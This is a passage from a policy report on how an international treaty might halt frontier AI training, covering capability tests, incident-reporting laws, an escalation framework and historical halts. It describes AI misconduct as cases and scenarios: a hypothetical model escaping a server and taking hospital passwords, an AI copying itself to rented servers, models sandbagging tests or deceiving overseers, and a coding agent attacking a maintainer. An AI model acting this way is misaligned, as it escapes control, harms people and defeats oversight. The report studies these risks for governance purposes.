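AISI's hacking tasks have a similar problem. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in May, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed almost all of AISI's longest tasks, even with the 2.5-million-token cap. The longest task was 12 hours long, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, its 14-hour estimate is an extrapolation.

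An exhausted test suite can still trigger a halt if the threshold is within its range. If the limit is 10 hours and a model completes nearly every 12-hour task, the parties know enough to halt. But the suite cannot distinguish a model that can work for two days from one that can work for two months, so it is no use for a threshold set far above present abilities, or for deciding when to resume if that requires models to pass harder tests, as Alaga and Schuett suggest.

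### Strong scores and weak effects

Capability tests can also cause false alarms by overstating what a model can do, because test tasks are unusually well defined. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* points out that a task specified precisely enough to test a model on is also specified precisely enough to train a model on. Outside the test, people have to work out what the task is, and much of the work may be physical.

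The best evidence of this gap comes from biology. Models have outperformed experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models help beginners in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

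The participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025 to attempt five tasks that together model how someone would make a virus from a known genetic sequence. They worked alone, without protocols, and chose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from. The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%).

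A treaty that halted training whenever a model beat experts on written biology tests might therefore have halted it in 2025 because of models that made no measurable difference to whether beginners finished this work. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource.

However, the trial may have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. Because so few people did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%. In an analysis added afterwards, the team pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74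 to 2.62 times. The participants also had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to join the steps into one project, so the trial provides little evidence about whether anyone could have made a weapon.

The trial's biggest limitation for a decision today is the age of the models it tested. Two newer models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, came out during the trial, but the AI group had GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last few days. The results appeared in February 2026, six months after the final session. A laboratory trial can correct a misleading written test, but at this pace its results apply to models that developers have already replaced.

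### Testing after training has finished

Even an accurate test can come too late to affect the training run that produced the model, as Heron's did in its eighth week. Developers run many of their most important tests before "deployment", which usually means public release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its risk assessment to externally deployed models, and to internal ones only "in some cases". A newsletter commentary, *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, claims that companies often start using their most capable models internally months before release. A failed test just before release can block the release, but by then the developer may have begun training the next model.

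Internal use can also expose problems that the tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model trained for very long tasks. During limited internal use, staff saw new kinds of failure that the company's pre-deployment tests had not captured, so a trigger tied to those tests would not have fired. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from what it had learned and then restored limited access.

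Testing during training would give the signal earlier. A developer regularly saves copies of a model as it trains, and evaluators could test these copies while the run continues. Heron's pretraining takes 35 days. Suppose evaluators take a copy every seven days and need five days to test it. If Heron acquires a dangerous ability just after they take a copy, they will learn of it 12 days later, when the developer has completed another third of the run. The developer could instead stop training during each test, but four tests would add 20 days to the run. Either approach would be much better than first testing the model in the eighth week.

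The tests would have to be frequent because models can change quickly. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* compares saved copies of an open model from different stages of its training. Two versions differed only by about three more weeks of the final stage, yet the later one mentioned roughly twice as often that it was being tested. The post warns that OLMo's training differs from that of frontier models, so the figure may not carry over. Half-trained copies may also look less capable than the finished model will be, because they have not been through the later rounds of training that teach a model to use its knowledge on practical tasks. Evaluators might need to put each copy through a short version of those rounds before testing it.

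In August 2026, evidence about capability affected training. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, while it did smaller runs and evaluations. OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the company's "Critical" level for hacking. A security incident also contributed to the decision, so the capability evidence was not the only trigger. But OpenAI could stop some training only because it had looked for hacking ability before release.

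### Who sets and runs the tests

A developer that wants to stay below a threshold can cap the model's tokens at 2.5 million, count cheating as failure and test the model only before release. Each of these makes a halt less likely without falsifying anything, and all are ordinary practices that an honest evaluator might choose.

Schuett and colleagues surveyed experts in autumn 2024, and 44% of those invited took part. The respondents generally agreed that conflicts of interest can influence both how people set thresholds and how they decide whether a model has crossed them. They did not want companies or governments to set thresholds alone, and they thought outsiders should be able to verify the results. The survey did not ask directly whether thresholds were a suitable tool, but some participants doubted that they were because the methods were so weak.

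When formal tests stop giving clear results, even more depends on the developer's judgement. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* claims that Anthropic's decision about whether one model had reached a threshold for autonomy rested mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees. They may know the model better than anyone else, but they also work for the company that would be worse off with a different answer.

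Outside evaluators are the obvious remedy, but even METR, one of the most experienced, is not fully independent of developers. It does not accept payment for its risk assessments, according to METR's *Featured Research*, but developers provide access and tokens. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR says that the review did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. It therefore warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. An evaluator with the power to trigger an international halt would need access that the developer could not withdraw, and the right to report the result to the other parties without anyone's approval.

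Outside evaluators can examine models that have not been publicly released. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided access to their most capable internal models, along with non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) argues that, at least for the risk that models act against their developers' wishes, repeating such company-wide assessments is much more promising than assessing a single model at its public release. Regular assessments would also make it harder for a developer to time the test to its advantage. But participation was voluntary, so a company with something to hide could have declined.

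### Safety margins and limit evals

If tests tend to understate ability, the parties could set the trigger below the level they fear. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's framework that treats any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". AISI's figures suggest that a test with the small budget would need a threshold of about 2 hours to catch a model that can do 14-hour hacking tasks on a large budget. But that threshold would also stop models that could not reach 14 hours on any budget, and the parties will tolerate only a limited number of needless halts.

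Karnofsky wants each tripwire to have a limit eval, a very hard test that would get closer to the real danger. For biological weapons, a model might have to guide an amateur through an entire harmless task as difficult as making the weapon. Evaluators would not need to run this test on every model, because they could design tests that are easier to run and that measure abilities the limit eval requires, such as answering technical questions correctly. A model that failed these easier tests should fail the limit eval too. A model that passed the limit eval might still be unable to cause a disaster in the real world, but nobody would have a practical way to check. Karnofsky therefore thinks developers should assume a strong possibility that such a model has the dangerous capability and act accordingly.

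Hong and colleagues' trial resembles such a test, though it is smaller and simpler. It required a laboratory, 153 participants and eight weeks, which gives some idea of what a limit eval would involve. Heron's entire pretraining takes five weeks, so if training continued during an eight-week limit eval, the run would finish before the result arrived. The parties could reduce this problem by suspending training whenever a model passes the cheap tests, and lifting the suspension if it fails the limit eval. A false alarm would then delay training by about two months, which governments are more likely to tolerate than an open-ended halt.

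This arrangement still relies on easy tests to identify which models need a limit eval. Karnofsky's reasoning that a model which fails an easy test would also fail a hard one holds only if the model performs as well as it can. If a model deliberately underperformed on the easy tests, evaluators would have no reason to run the limit eval. They could protect against this by running the limit eval on a random selection of models that had failed the easy tests, but each limit eval takes eight weeks, so they could not do this often.

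## How would a halt triggered by incidents work?

For an incident to trigger a halt, someone has to establish that an AI system caused it and that halting the training of new models is a sensible response. Laws in the European Union and California already define serious AI incidents, but they require reporting an incident, not stopping training.

### What the law counts as an incident

Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, compare the two laws. The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these outcomes:

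- a person's death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Under the EU's AI Act, companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

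California's SB 53 uses the term "critical safety incident", which covers four situations:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

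A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model taking certain actions, such as giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Developers generally must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it.

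The two laws would treat Heron, the report's invented model, differently. When a criminal gang uses Heron to lock hospital computers and patients die, the attack meets the EU definition because Heron contributed at least indirectly to a death. The attack probably would not count under California's SB 53, even if 60 patients died, because the gang was directing the model. Heron's earlier escape, in which it obtained the hospital passwords, injured nobody, so it would not be a loss-of-control incident under SB 53. It would meet the EU definition only if obtaining the passwords breached fundamental-rights obligations.

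Neither definition would make a good halt trigger as it stands. One death meets the EU Act's definition, so a halt tied to it could stop frontier training because a patient died after a hospital's diagnostic program missed a tumour. California's definition is narrower, but its 15-day reporting deadline is slow for a halt trigger. In that time, Heron's developer could complete 43% of another training run of the same size.

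### An agreement made after the disaster

Alaga and Schuett's pausing scheme and Scholefield and colleagues' treaty both tie a halt to findings about a model, not to an incident. Even without a trigger, an incident could lead to a halt by persuading governments to negotiate one. One of three stories in Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) describes how this might happen. They consider the stories plausible but do not necessarily predict them.

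In one scenario, set in the late 2020s, AI systems can do much of the work of AI research, and the United States and China have each merged their AI companies into a national project. One system escapes its security measures, copies itself to rented servers and carries out a cyberattack that takes down critical infrastructure and kills hundreds of people. Other countries help to find and delete every copy. Governments conclude that worse will follow, but the United States and China each fear that the other will keep racing ahead. They therefore agree to restrict the size of new training runs, which could mean anything from slowing down to stopping completely.

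The incident in this story is a warning shot rather than a trigger because nobody had agreed beforehand how governments would have to respond to it. After the attack, the two governments have to negotiate the terms of the restriction and work out how to check on each other. If they had agreed on a trigger in advance, they would not have to negotiate the terms, but they would still need a way to verify the halt. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start counting chips in data centres immediately if governments let them in. Most of the other methods they examine still need years of research. One of the more promising, a tamper-resistant processor added to existing AI chips, could probably be designed and tested in under two years. Governments that wanted an incident to stop training within days would have to build the inspection system beforehand.

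### Eight criteria and three outcomes

Gomez and colleagues have worked out in detail how an incident could lead to an international response, though the response they have in mind is not a halt. Their framework is a flowchart of eight criteria:

1. Was AI a causal factor? Assessors record whether their confidence is high, medium or low. They keep a low-confidence case under review while they gather more evidence.
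2. Is the system in scope? The framework excludes no field, not even defence.
3. Does the incident meet one of three conditions for immediate escalation?
4. Is it part of a pattern? If it shares a root cause with another recent incident, assessors add up the harm and treat the incidents as one. "Recent" means within about 30, 60 or 90 days, depending on the type of cause.
5. Has harm occurred in a recognised category, and has it reached level 4 ("severe") or level 5 ("catastrophic") on a five-level scale?
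6. Does containing the incident, or responding to its spread, require international coordination?
7. Does irreversible harm in one country have consequences for others?
8. Was there a near miss that could have caused harm at level 4 or 5, through a failure that might also affect other developers or countries?

Each incident leads to escalation, an alert or no action, which the flowchart labels "discard". Escalation mobilises an international response, while an alert provides information or support. A yes to criterion 3, 5 or 7 leads to escalation, and a yes to criterion 8 leads to an alert. Criterion 6 leads to escalation if harm is confirmed in two or more countries. If harm is still spreading across borders, it leads to escalation when containment needs action abroad or the harm is irreversible, and otherwise to an alert.

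Criterion 6 has no minimum severity. Read literally, it covers a chatbot error that cost one customer in France and another in Belgium a few euros each. Escalating such an error might be acceptable if escalation means a call between regulators, but a halt would need a much higher severity threshold.

Gomez and colleagues measure irreversibility with a number, D, which is the share of the damage that nobody can undo, from 0 (fully reversible) to 1 (permanent). Assessors estimate D separately for stopping the harmful process, regaining control of the system, restoring its technical state and restoring society to its earlier condition. At first they use the worst value consistent with the early reports. Gomez and colleagues justify this with an argument from environmental economics that when damage may be permanent and its extent is uncertain, it is worth keeping options open until better information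 arrives.

Suppose the night-shift engineer has just cut Heron's connection. D is close to 0 for stopping the process, but until someone has searched for hidden copies, the worst-case D for control is 1. The framework then also sets D to 1 for technical and social recovery, since both depend on control. A halt trigger based on this estimate would fire after almost every escape, so it would suit a pause of a few days, while the search continues, better than an open-ended halt.

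### Triggers that need no confirmed harm

Criterion 3 is the part of the framework that most resembles a halt trigger, because it requires neither a vote nor a body count. An incident escalates immediately if any of these conditions is met:

- An AI system has given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The weights of a model that could significantly help people misuse it have been stolen or otherwise taken, and nobody has confirmed that they are contained.
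- The developer cannot confirm that it is able to intervene in, correct or shut down an AI system.

The closest precedent is the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, which took effect in 2007. A country normally decides whether to notify the WHO of an outbreak by asking whether it is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread internationally and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If the answer to at least two of these questions is yes, the country must notify the WHO within 24 hours. It must always report smallpox, wild poliovirus, SARS and new subtypes of human influenza, even if only one person is ill.

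*When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, by Gomez and Machado, proposes three conditions for such a response: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the danger developing and the harm it causes. Theft of model weights shows why the last condition matters. The developer may notice the theft within hours, but Gomez and Machado point out that it is unlikely to see what the thieves do next. If the rules require proof of harm, the report may arrive too late for anyone to intervene.

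The analogy with disease has limits. A laboratory can identify smallpox, but deciding whether a chatbot's advice was "expert-level" takes the same kind of judgement as deciding whether a model has reached one of Karnofsky's tripwires. The condition about control is also too broad. A developer can't shut down the copies of a model once it has published the weights, so a literal reading would require escalating every such release. And the WHO's list creates a duty to notify, not to close borders. A treaty could borrow the list for its halt trigger, but its drafters would have to justify a far more severe consequence.

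### Ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues tested the framework on ten documented incidents and on variants in which they changed details such as the number of countries affected.

| Incident | Outcome |
|---|---|
| State-linked hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate |
| Users of xAI's Grok generated sexualised images of real people, including children, at up to about 6,700 an hour | Escalate |
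| About 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors such as signs of psychosis or suicidal thoughts | Escalate |
| Russian military intelligence funded an influence campaign that used AI-generated news | Escalate |
| A Russian-linked network planted disinformation online for AI models to absorb in training | Escalate |
| Researchers found an exposed database of 1.5 million access tokens on Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert |
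| An AI coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert |
| Indian authorities disrupted an alleged plot to use ricin, with unconfirmed AI involvement | Discard |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets, with minimal human review | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly failed to warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |

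The test helped find weak points, but it could not show how often the framework gives the right answer. The same people designed and applied the criteria, and they acknowledge that other assessors might have judged differently.

Some of the results are hard to reconcile with the criteria. The military case was discarded as out of scope, although the framework excludes no field and Gomez and colleagues estimated that the case would otherwise have been the most severe of the ten. In one passage, the Grok case escalates because the combined harm is severe, while in another no category of harm reaches level 4 and the case escalates only because it crossed borders. Either reason would be enough for an exchange of information, but if the treaty halted training only for severe harm, companies would have to stop only under the first.

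A training halt would also have been poorly suited to most of the incidents that escalated. Grok was already in use, so protecting people from its images meant restricting or withdrawing the feature. A halt might even have made it harder to repair models that had absorbed Russian disinformation. Gomez and colleagues think a full technical recovery would require developers to retrain the affected models together, which a strict halt could forbid.

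### The ricin plot and the coding agent

Indian authorities announced the alleged ricin plot in November 2025. The accused was a qualified doctor who already knew some toxicology, and it was unclear whether he had used AI. Under criterion 1, a case with this uncertainty should stay under review while investigators look for evidence. The base case nevertheless ended with the incident being discarded, which is hard to reconcile with that rule.

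Suppose investigators then found a conversation in which a chatbot had given the doctor expert-level instructions for making ricin. The case would escalate immediately under criterion 3, even though nobody had been poisoned. The criterion would apply even if he could have managed without the chatbot, because it requires only that a system provided such help. If the chatbot had only repeated what any toxicology textbook explains, criterion 3 would not apply. The case might still lead to an alert under criterion 8 if the plot had come close to causing severe harm and the chatbot's answer revealed a weakness that other models shared.

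One chat log could therefore move the case from no action to the highest level of response. The police might find the log on the suspect's phone. If not, they would have to get it from the AI company, which might not know they were looking for it. A halt trigger for weapons assistance would need a fast, lawful way for investigators to ask every major developer about a suspect.

By contrast, there was no doubt that AI was involved in the coding agent's case, from February 2026. After the maintainer of a software project rejected a change the agent had submitted, the agent researched him and publicly attacked him, apparently without anyone telling it to. Neither its operator nor the model behind it was identified.

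That makes criterion 3 hard to apply. If nobody knows who runs an agent, nobody can confirm that its developer can shut it down, so the case would escalate under a strict reading. Gomez and colleagues classified it as an alert, so they evidently did not read the condition that strictly. The harm to one man's reputation would probably not reach level 4. The case most plausibly qualifies as an alert under criterion 6, because other agents could easily behave the same way in other countries, but containing this one did not require foreign help and the harm was not clearly irreversible.

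An alert seems about right for one hostile post. If several agents built on different models published hostile posts within 90 days, criterion 4 would combine the cases, and the result could change. The original incident would also fail as a halt trigger because the model was not identified, so the parties could not tell whether it was a frontier model or whose training was involved.

### Why reporting rules miss incidents

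Gomez and colleagues found three design patterns in existing rules that can let serious incidents go undetected, and a shorter version of their paper adds a fourth.

The requirement for confirmed harm matters most for a halt. It causes problems well beyond cases of stolen weights, because the developers who see the early signs have the least incentive to report them, while hospitals and police may see the consequences without knowing that a model was involved. The EU's code of practice has no separate channel for reporting near misses. They can be included in a report on a serious incident, in some cases a final report filed up to 60 days after the incident is resolved. Gomez and colleagues regard the gap between what developers and others can see as an argument for mandatory reporting before harm is confirmed.

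Rules that assess each incident separately also miss harm that accumulates. Millions of Grok images might have caused an international emergency, even though no single image would have. EU financial regulation deals with a similar problem by making banks combine related computer failures over a rolling six-month period. Combining AI incidents this way would require data from several companies, because one developer can reliably recognise only patterns that come from its own technology.

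Some legal thresholds are also difficult to apply quickly. Lawyers could argue for months about whether an incident infringes obligations that protect fundamental rights. The EU's financial rules use measures that people can check during a crisis, such as whether an outage has lasted more than 24 hours or affected more than 100,000 clients. A halt trigger could use similar measures for hospitals or power grids, though numerical thresholds would exclude harms that are difficult to count.

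The shorter paper also covers harm that has no clear beginning or end. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users showed signs of conditions such as psychosis or mania. A trigger set at that rate would be met constantly, but if the rate is accepted as normal, nobody may notice when it gets worse. Gomez and colleagues recommend setting a baseline and escalating when the rate rises well above it, as financial regulators do with fraud. A halt would need such a baseline even more, because without one the parties could not say when training might resume.

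Even with better reporting, developers would miss some incidents. The Russian influence campaign left no signal in any AI company's systems, so a trigger that relied only on company reports would not have fired. Intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors uncovered the campaign.

### From escalation to a halt

To turn this framework into a halt trigger, states would first have to choose a severity level. Level 4 covers serious and possibly lasting effects on individuals or organisations, which is probably too low a threshold for a halt. Level 5 covers widespread harm, such as a major infrastructure failure, and is a more plausible starting point. The three conditions for immediate escalation would need a separate rule, because there may be no harm to measure when they are met.

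States would also have to agree on how much AI must have contributed to an incident and how certain they must be of its role. SB 53 requires a model to "materially contribute" to a catastrophic risk. The EU Act also covers indirect causes, and its code of practice allows companies to report when a causal link is only reasonably likely. The WHO's rules go further and cover events merely "associated with" a listed disease, since the cause of an outbreak is often unknown when a country has to report it. After the hospital attack, investigators might easily show that Heron was involved, but take months to show that the attack would have failed without it. If several AI agents from different companies had interacted, even identifying the one responsible could be difficult.

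A treaty could deal with this by using two standards of proof. A reasonable likelihood that AI contributed to the incident would justify a short suspension, while a longer halt would require evidence that the contribution was material. This approach would also help with staged incidents. Gomez and colleagues leave intent out of their criteria because assessors can rarely determine it at the start and can issue a warning without it. But a government is unlikely to accept a long halt while it suspects that a rival arranged the incident.

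Someone would then have to confirm the facts. The developer has the logs but also an interest in the result, and the country where the harm occurred may have neither the logs nor the expertise to read them. An international body could combine information from both if it had a legal right to obtain it. A halt agreement could borrow its timetable from the EU's cybersecurity rules, which require an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. The early warning could oblige the developer to preserve its records and suspend its own training. The parties could decide on day three whether everyone else should stop, and after a month whether to continue the halt.

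The link between the incident and training is the hardest thing to specify, but the root causes in criterion 4 offer a way to do it. Some incidents have a technical cause, such as a flaw in one model or in shared software, and the obvious response is to repair or withdraw that model or software. Others result from how people use AI, for example in companion chatbots, and the response is to change those products. The best reason for a halt is the same dangerous behaviour appearing independently in models from different developers, because that is the best evidence that the behaviour comes with increasing capability and that the next generation may be worse. This evidence is slow to gather, and Gomez and colleagues allow about 90 days for connecting such cases because the reports have to accumulate across companies.

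Heron escaped because its server was badly configured, and the developer could fix that in an afternoon. But Heron also escaped without being asked to, and a more capable successor might do the same even on a properly configured server. Whether the incident justified a halt would depend on whether the treaty treated the server's configuration or Heron's behavior as the cause.

### A plan for the first 48 hours

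Emergency planners could prepare a halt in advance. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines how the US government could respond to three hypothetical crises. In one, a company uses a new model to automate its AI research, which speeds up about tenfold. Tests suggest that the model will soon be able to deceive its overseers and break out of its secure environment. The safety team asks for a slowdown, but the company's leaders refuse because they fear a less careful competitor.

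Within 48 hours of detecting the warning signs, the government should halt development of the dangerous system, secure its weights and bring together AI and national security experts. No one has been harmed at this point, so this is closer to a capability trigger than an incident trigger. The plan is still relevant because the government would need the same arrangements after an accident: someone to receive the warning, someone with the authority to order a halt, and a way to reach the company and its data centres.

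Wasil and colleagues describe several ways those arrangements could fail. Under the federal rules in force in 2024, a developer had to share the results of safety tests but did not have to report a worrying ability that its engineers noticed outside a formal test. A junior official who heard about such an ability might not know whom to tell. A senior official might dismiss the warning because they did not understand why a model that is good at AI research is a security threat. To prevent these failures, Wasil and colleagues recommend inspectors inside AI companies, a hotline with trained staff, and written plans that specify the "red-lines" or "triggers" for an emergency response. The plans should include contact details for AI companies and computing providers, and officials should rehearse them in regular drills.

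In the other two crises, a foreign state steals a model's weights, or a company publishes the weights of a model that can help people make biological weapons. Wasil and colleagues concentrate on preventing these losses rather than on a halt, because stopping the developer's training would not recover the copies. But any list of immediate triggers modelled on the WHO's would include weight theft, even though a halt by the victim could help the thief catch up.

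The 48-hour halt also applies to only one system in one country. In the weeks and years that follow, Wasil and colleagues expect the United States to take over the most advanced AI development and seek a verifiable agreement with China. If no agreement is possible, the United States might continue with a national project while restricting China's access to computing power. Even with a well-rehearsed domestic plan, an international halt would depend on negotiations that begin after the emergency, unless other governments had already agreed to stop on the same signal.

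## Have accidents or alarming findings produced international limits on other technologies?

Accidents and alarming findings have led to international limits on other technologies, but in the best-known cases governments did not agree to an immediate halt. Within five months of the Chernobyl nuclear disaster, they agreed on a treaty to warn each other about accidents, but it did not shut down any reactors. The quick halts came from people who controlled the work directly. Biologists twice suspended some of their own experiments, and the United States once stopped funding a type of virus research.

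| Case | What came first | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | A foreseen danger, with no known harm | Scientists halted some experiments, then worked under guidelines |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | A nuclear accident that released little radiation | Reform in the United States, no treaty |
| Ozone layer, 1974–1987 | A scientific finding | A treaty limiting the chemicals responsible |
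| Chernobyl, 1986 | Severe harm across borders | Treaties on notification and assistance |
| H5N1 bird flu, 2011 | An alarming experiment | Scientists halted similar experiments for a year |
| US government laboratories, 2014 | Accidents with dangerous germs | The US government paused some funding for three years |

### Two nuclear accidents

On 28 March 1979, a cooling failure and operators' mistakes led to a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Very little radiation escaped, but about 140,000 people left the area. After a presidential commission investigated, the US regulator reformed operator training and emergency planning, and the industry set up an institute to inspect its own plants. New reactor starts in the United States nearly stopped, although no one had imposed a halt. Utilities cancelled many planned reactors, and the regulator did not approve construction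 of any new ones until 2012. Rising costs had already slowed orders before the accident.

Other governments sent observers and reviewed their own rules, but they did not negotiate a treaty. The damage had stayed within the United States, and the accident had exposed failures that the country could fix by itself. In 1982, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began sending teams to review safety at nuclear plants, but only when a government invited them.

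Chernobyl was different because the radiation crossed borders. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and two days later workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout before the Soviet Union had admitted to an accident. No treaty had obliged the Soviet Union to warn its neighbours, which was an obvious gap in international law. The IAEA already had technical experts and treaty lawyers, and the Soviet Union was a member. A special session of the agency adopted two conventions on 26 September, five months after the explosion.

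The IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) requires a state to report the time, location and nature of an accident that could send a significant amount of radiation into another country. The duty also applies when a release is likely but has not yet happened. The convention needed the consent of only three states to enter into force, which it did on 27 October 1986. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* lists 136 parties. The IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) took effect in February 1987. Under it, states tell the agency which experts and equipment they could send in an emergency, but each state decides whether to help when another asks.

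Neither convention restricts how a state builds or runs its reactors. This probably explains much of the speed with which governments agreed to them, since a duty to notify requires almost nothing of a government until it has an accident. Many of the same governments would have lost a large part of their electricity under a treaty to shut down reactors.

### The ozone hole

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. For about ten years, manufacturers lobbied successfully against regulation. Then, in May 1985, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, a little over two years after the report.

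Much of the work was done before the report came out. The UN Environment Programme had spent years bringing governments together, and they had signed a framework convention two months earlier. DuPont, a leading manufacturer of CFCs, expected to profit from substitutes and came to support regulation.

The first version of the Montreal Protocol required governments only to freeze and then halve their use of the main CFCs. They later tightened the limits, and use of ozone-depleting substances fell by 98% from its 1990 level. The protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join.

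This is the only case here in which states agreed to stop making something. It shows that a scientific finding can lead to an international halt without a disaster first. But the halt came in stages over many years, and manufacturers had substitutes to sell. AI developers could keep selling their existing models during a training halt, but they would have no substitute for the next model.

### Scientists who stopped their own experiments

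In 1974, molecular biologists called for a moratorium on some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared that an altered microbe might spread disease, although nobody knew of any harm. *Scientists to Pause Research on Deadly Strain of Bird Flu* (Grady, 2012) dates the moratorium from 1974 to 1976. Other accounts date its end to February 1975, when scientists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions. The US National Institutes of Health, which funds much of the country's medical research, issued guidelines in 1976.

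Those guidelines lasted far longer than the moratorium. NIH did not propose replacing them until August 2026, when its *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed a policy that covers all biohazards. The scientists gave up a small part of their research for a year or two, and in return the field got rules that allowed it to grow for half a century.

The next halt by scientists began with an experiment on bird flu. The H5N1 virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. In September 2011, the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his team had mutated the virus to spread between ferrets, which researchers use to study how flu spreads among humans. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes him calling it "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".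 Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who ran laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had obtained a similar result.

The US government first tried to control the information rather than the research. On 20 December it asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish the main conclusions of the two studies without the details, according to Nature's *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012). The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, had advised the government to do this. In March 2012 the panel changed its mind and recommended publishing revised versions in full, unanimously for one paper and by 12 votes to 6 for the other.

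Meanwhile, 39 leading flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, had paused some of their H5N1 work. CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012) quotes the letter they published on 20 January, in which they promised that for 60 days they would do no research that led to H5N1 viruses more transmissible in mammals, and no experiments with live viruses already shown to spread between ferrets. US agencies that conducted or funded such work promised to abide by the pause. Fouchier admitted that he and his colleagues had worried that a government might stop the research if they did not pause it themselves.

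This halt began about four months after the announcement in Malta, when the viruses already existed. Like a capability trigger that fires after training has finished, it could prevent further experiments but not the one that had caused the alarm.

The pause on H5N1 transmission research was meant to last 60 days but lasted a year. Michael Osterholm, a member of the advisory panel, had warned at the start that nobody could devise and implement an international plan in two months. Countries disagreed even on how secure the laboratories should be. Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012), in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended*, noted that Canada required the highest containment level, 4, for H5N1 viruses that could spread efficiently between people. Dutch advisers still considered an enhanced level 3 sufficient.

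In January 2013, the researchers declared the moratorium over without having settled this disagreement. Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues wrote in *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu* that its aims "have been met in some countries and are close to being met in others". The people who wanted to do the experiments had decided when to stop and when conditions were good enough to resume. AI companies that paused by agreement would have the same conflict of interest.

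### The funding pause of 2014

The next halt, a pause in US funding for some gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous, followed accidents in other kinds of laboratory work. In 2014, leading US government laboratories reported that staff had shipped live anthrax bacteria instead of inactivated ones, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a mild bird flu culture with H5N1. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* gives these accidents as the reason for reassessing the risks of gain-of-function research.

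Epstein (2025) points out in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that none of the accidents had involved a deliberately enhanced virus. The connection was indirect but reasonable. If some of the country's best laboratories could lose track of smallpox, they could also lose control of a flu virus that had been made more contagious. An AI incident trigger would often have to rely on the same kind of inference, using a failure that did little harm as evidence that a more capable system might do a great deal.

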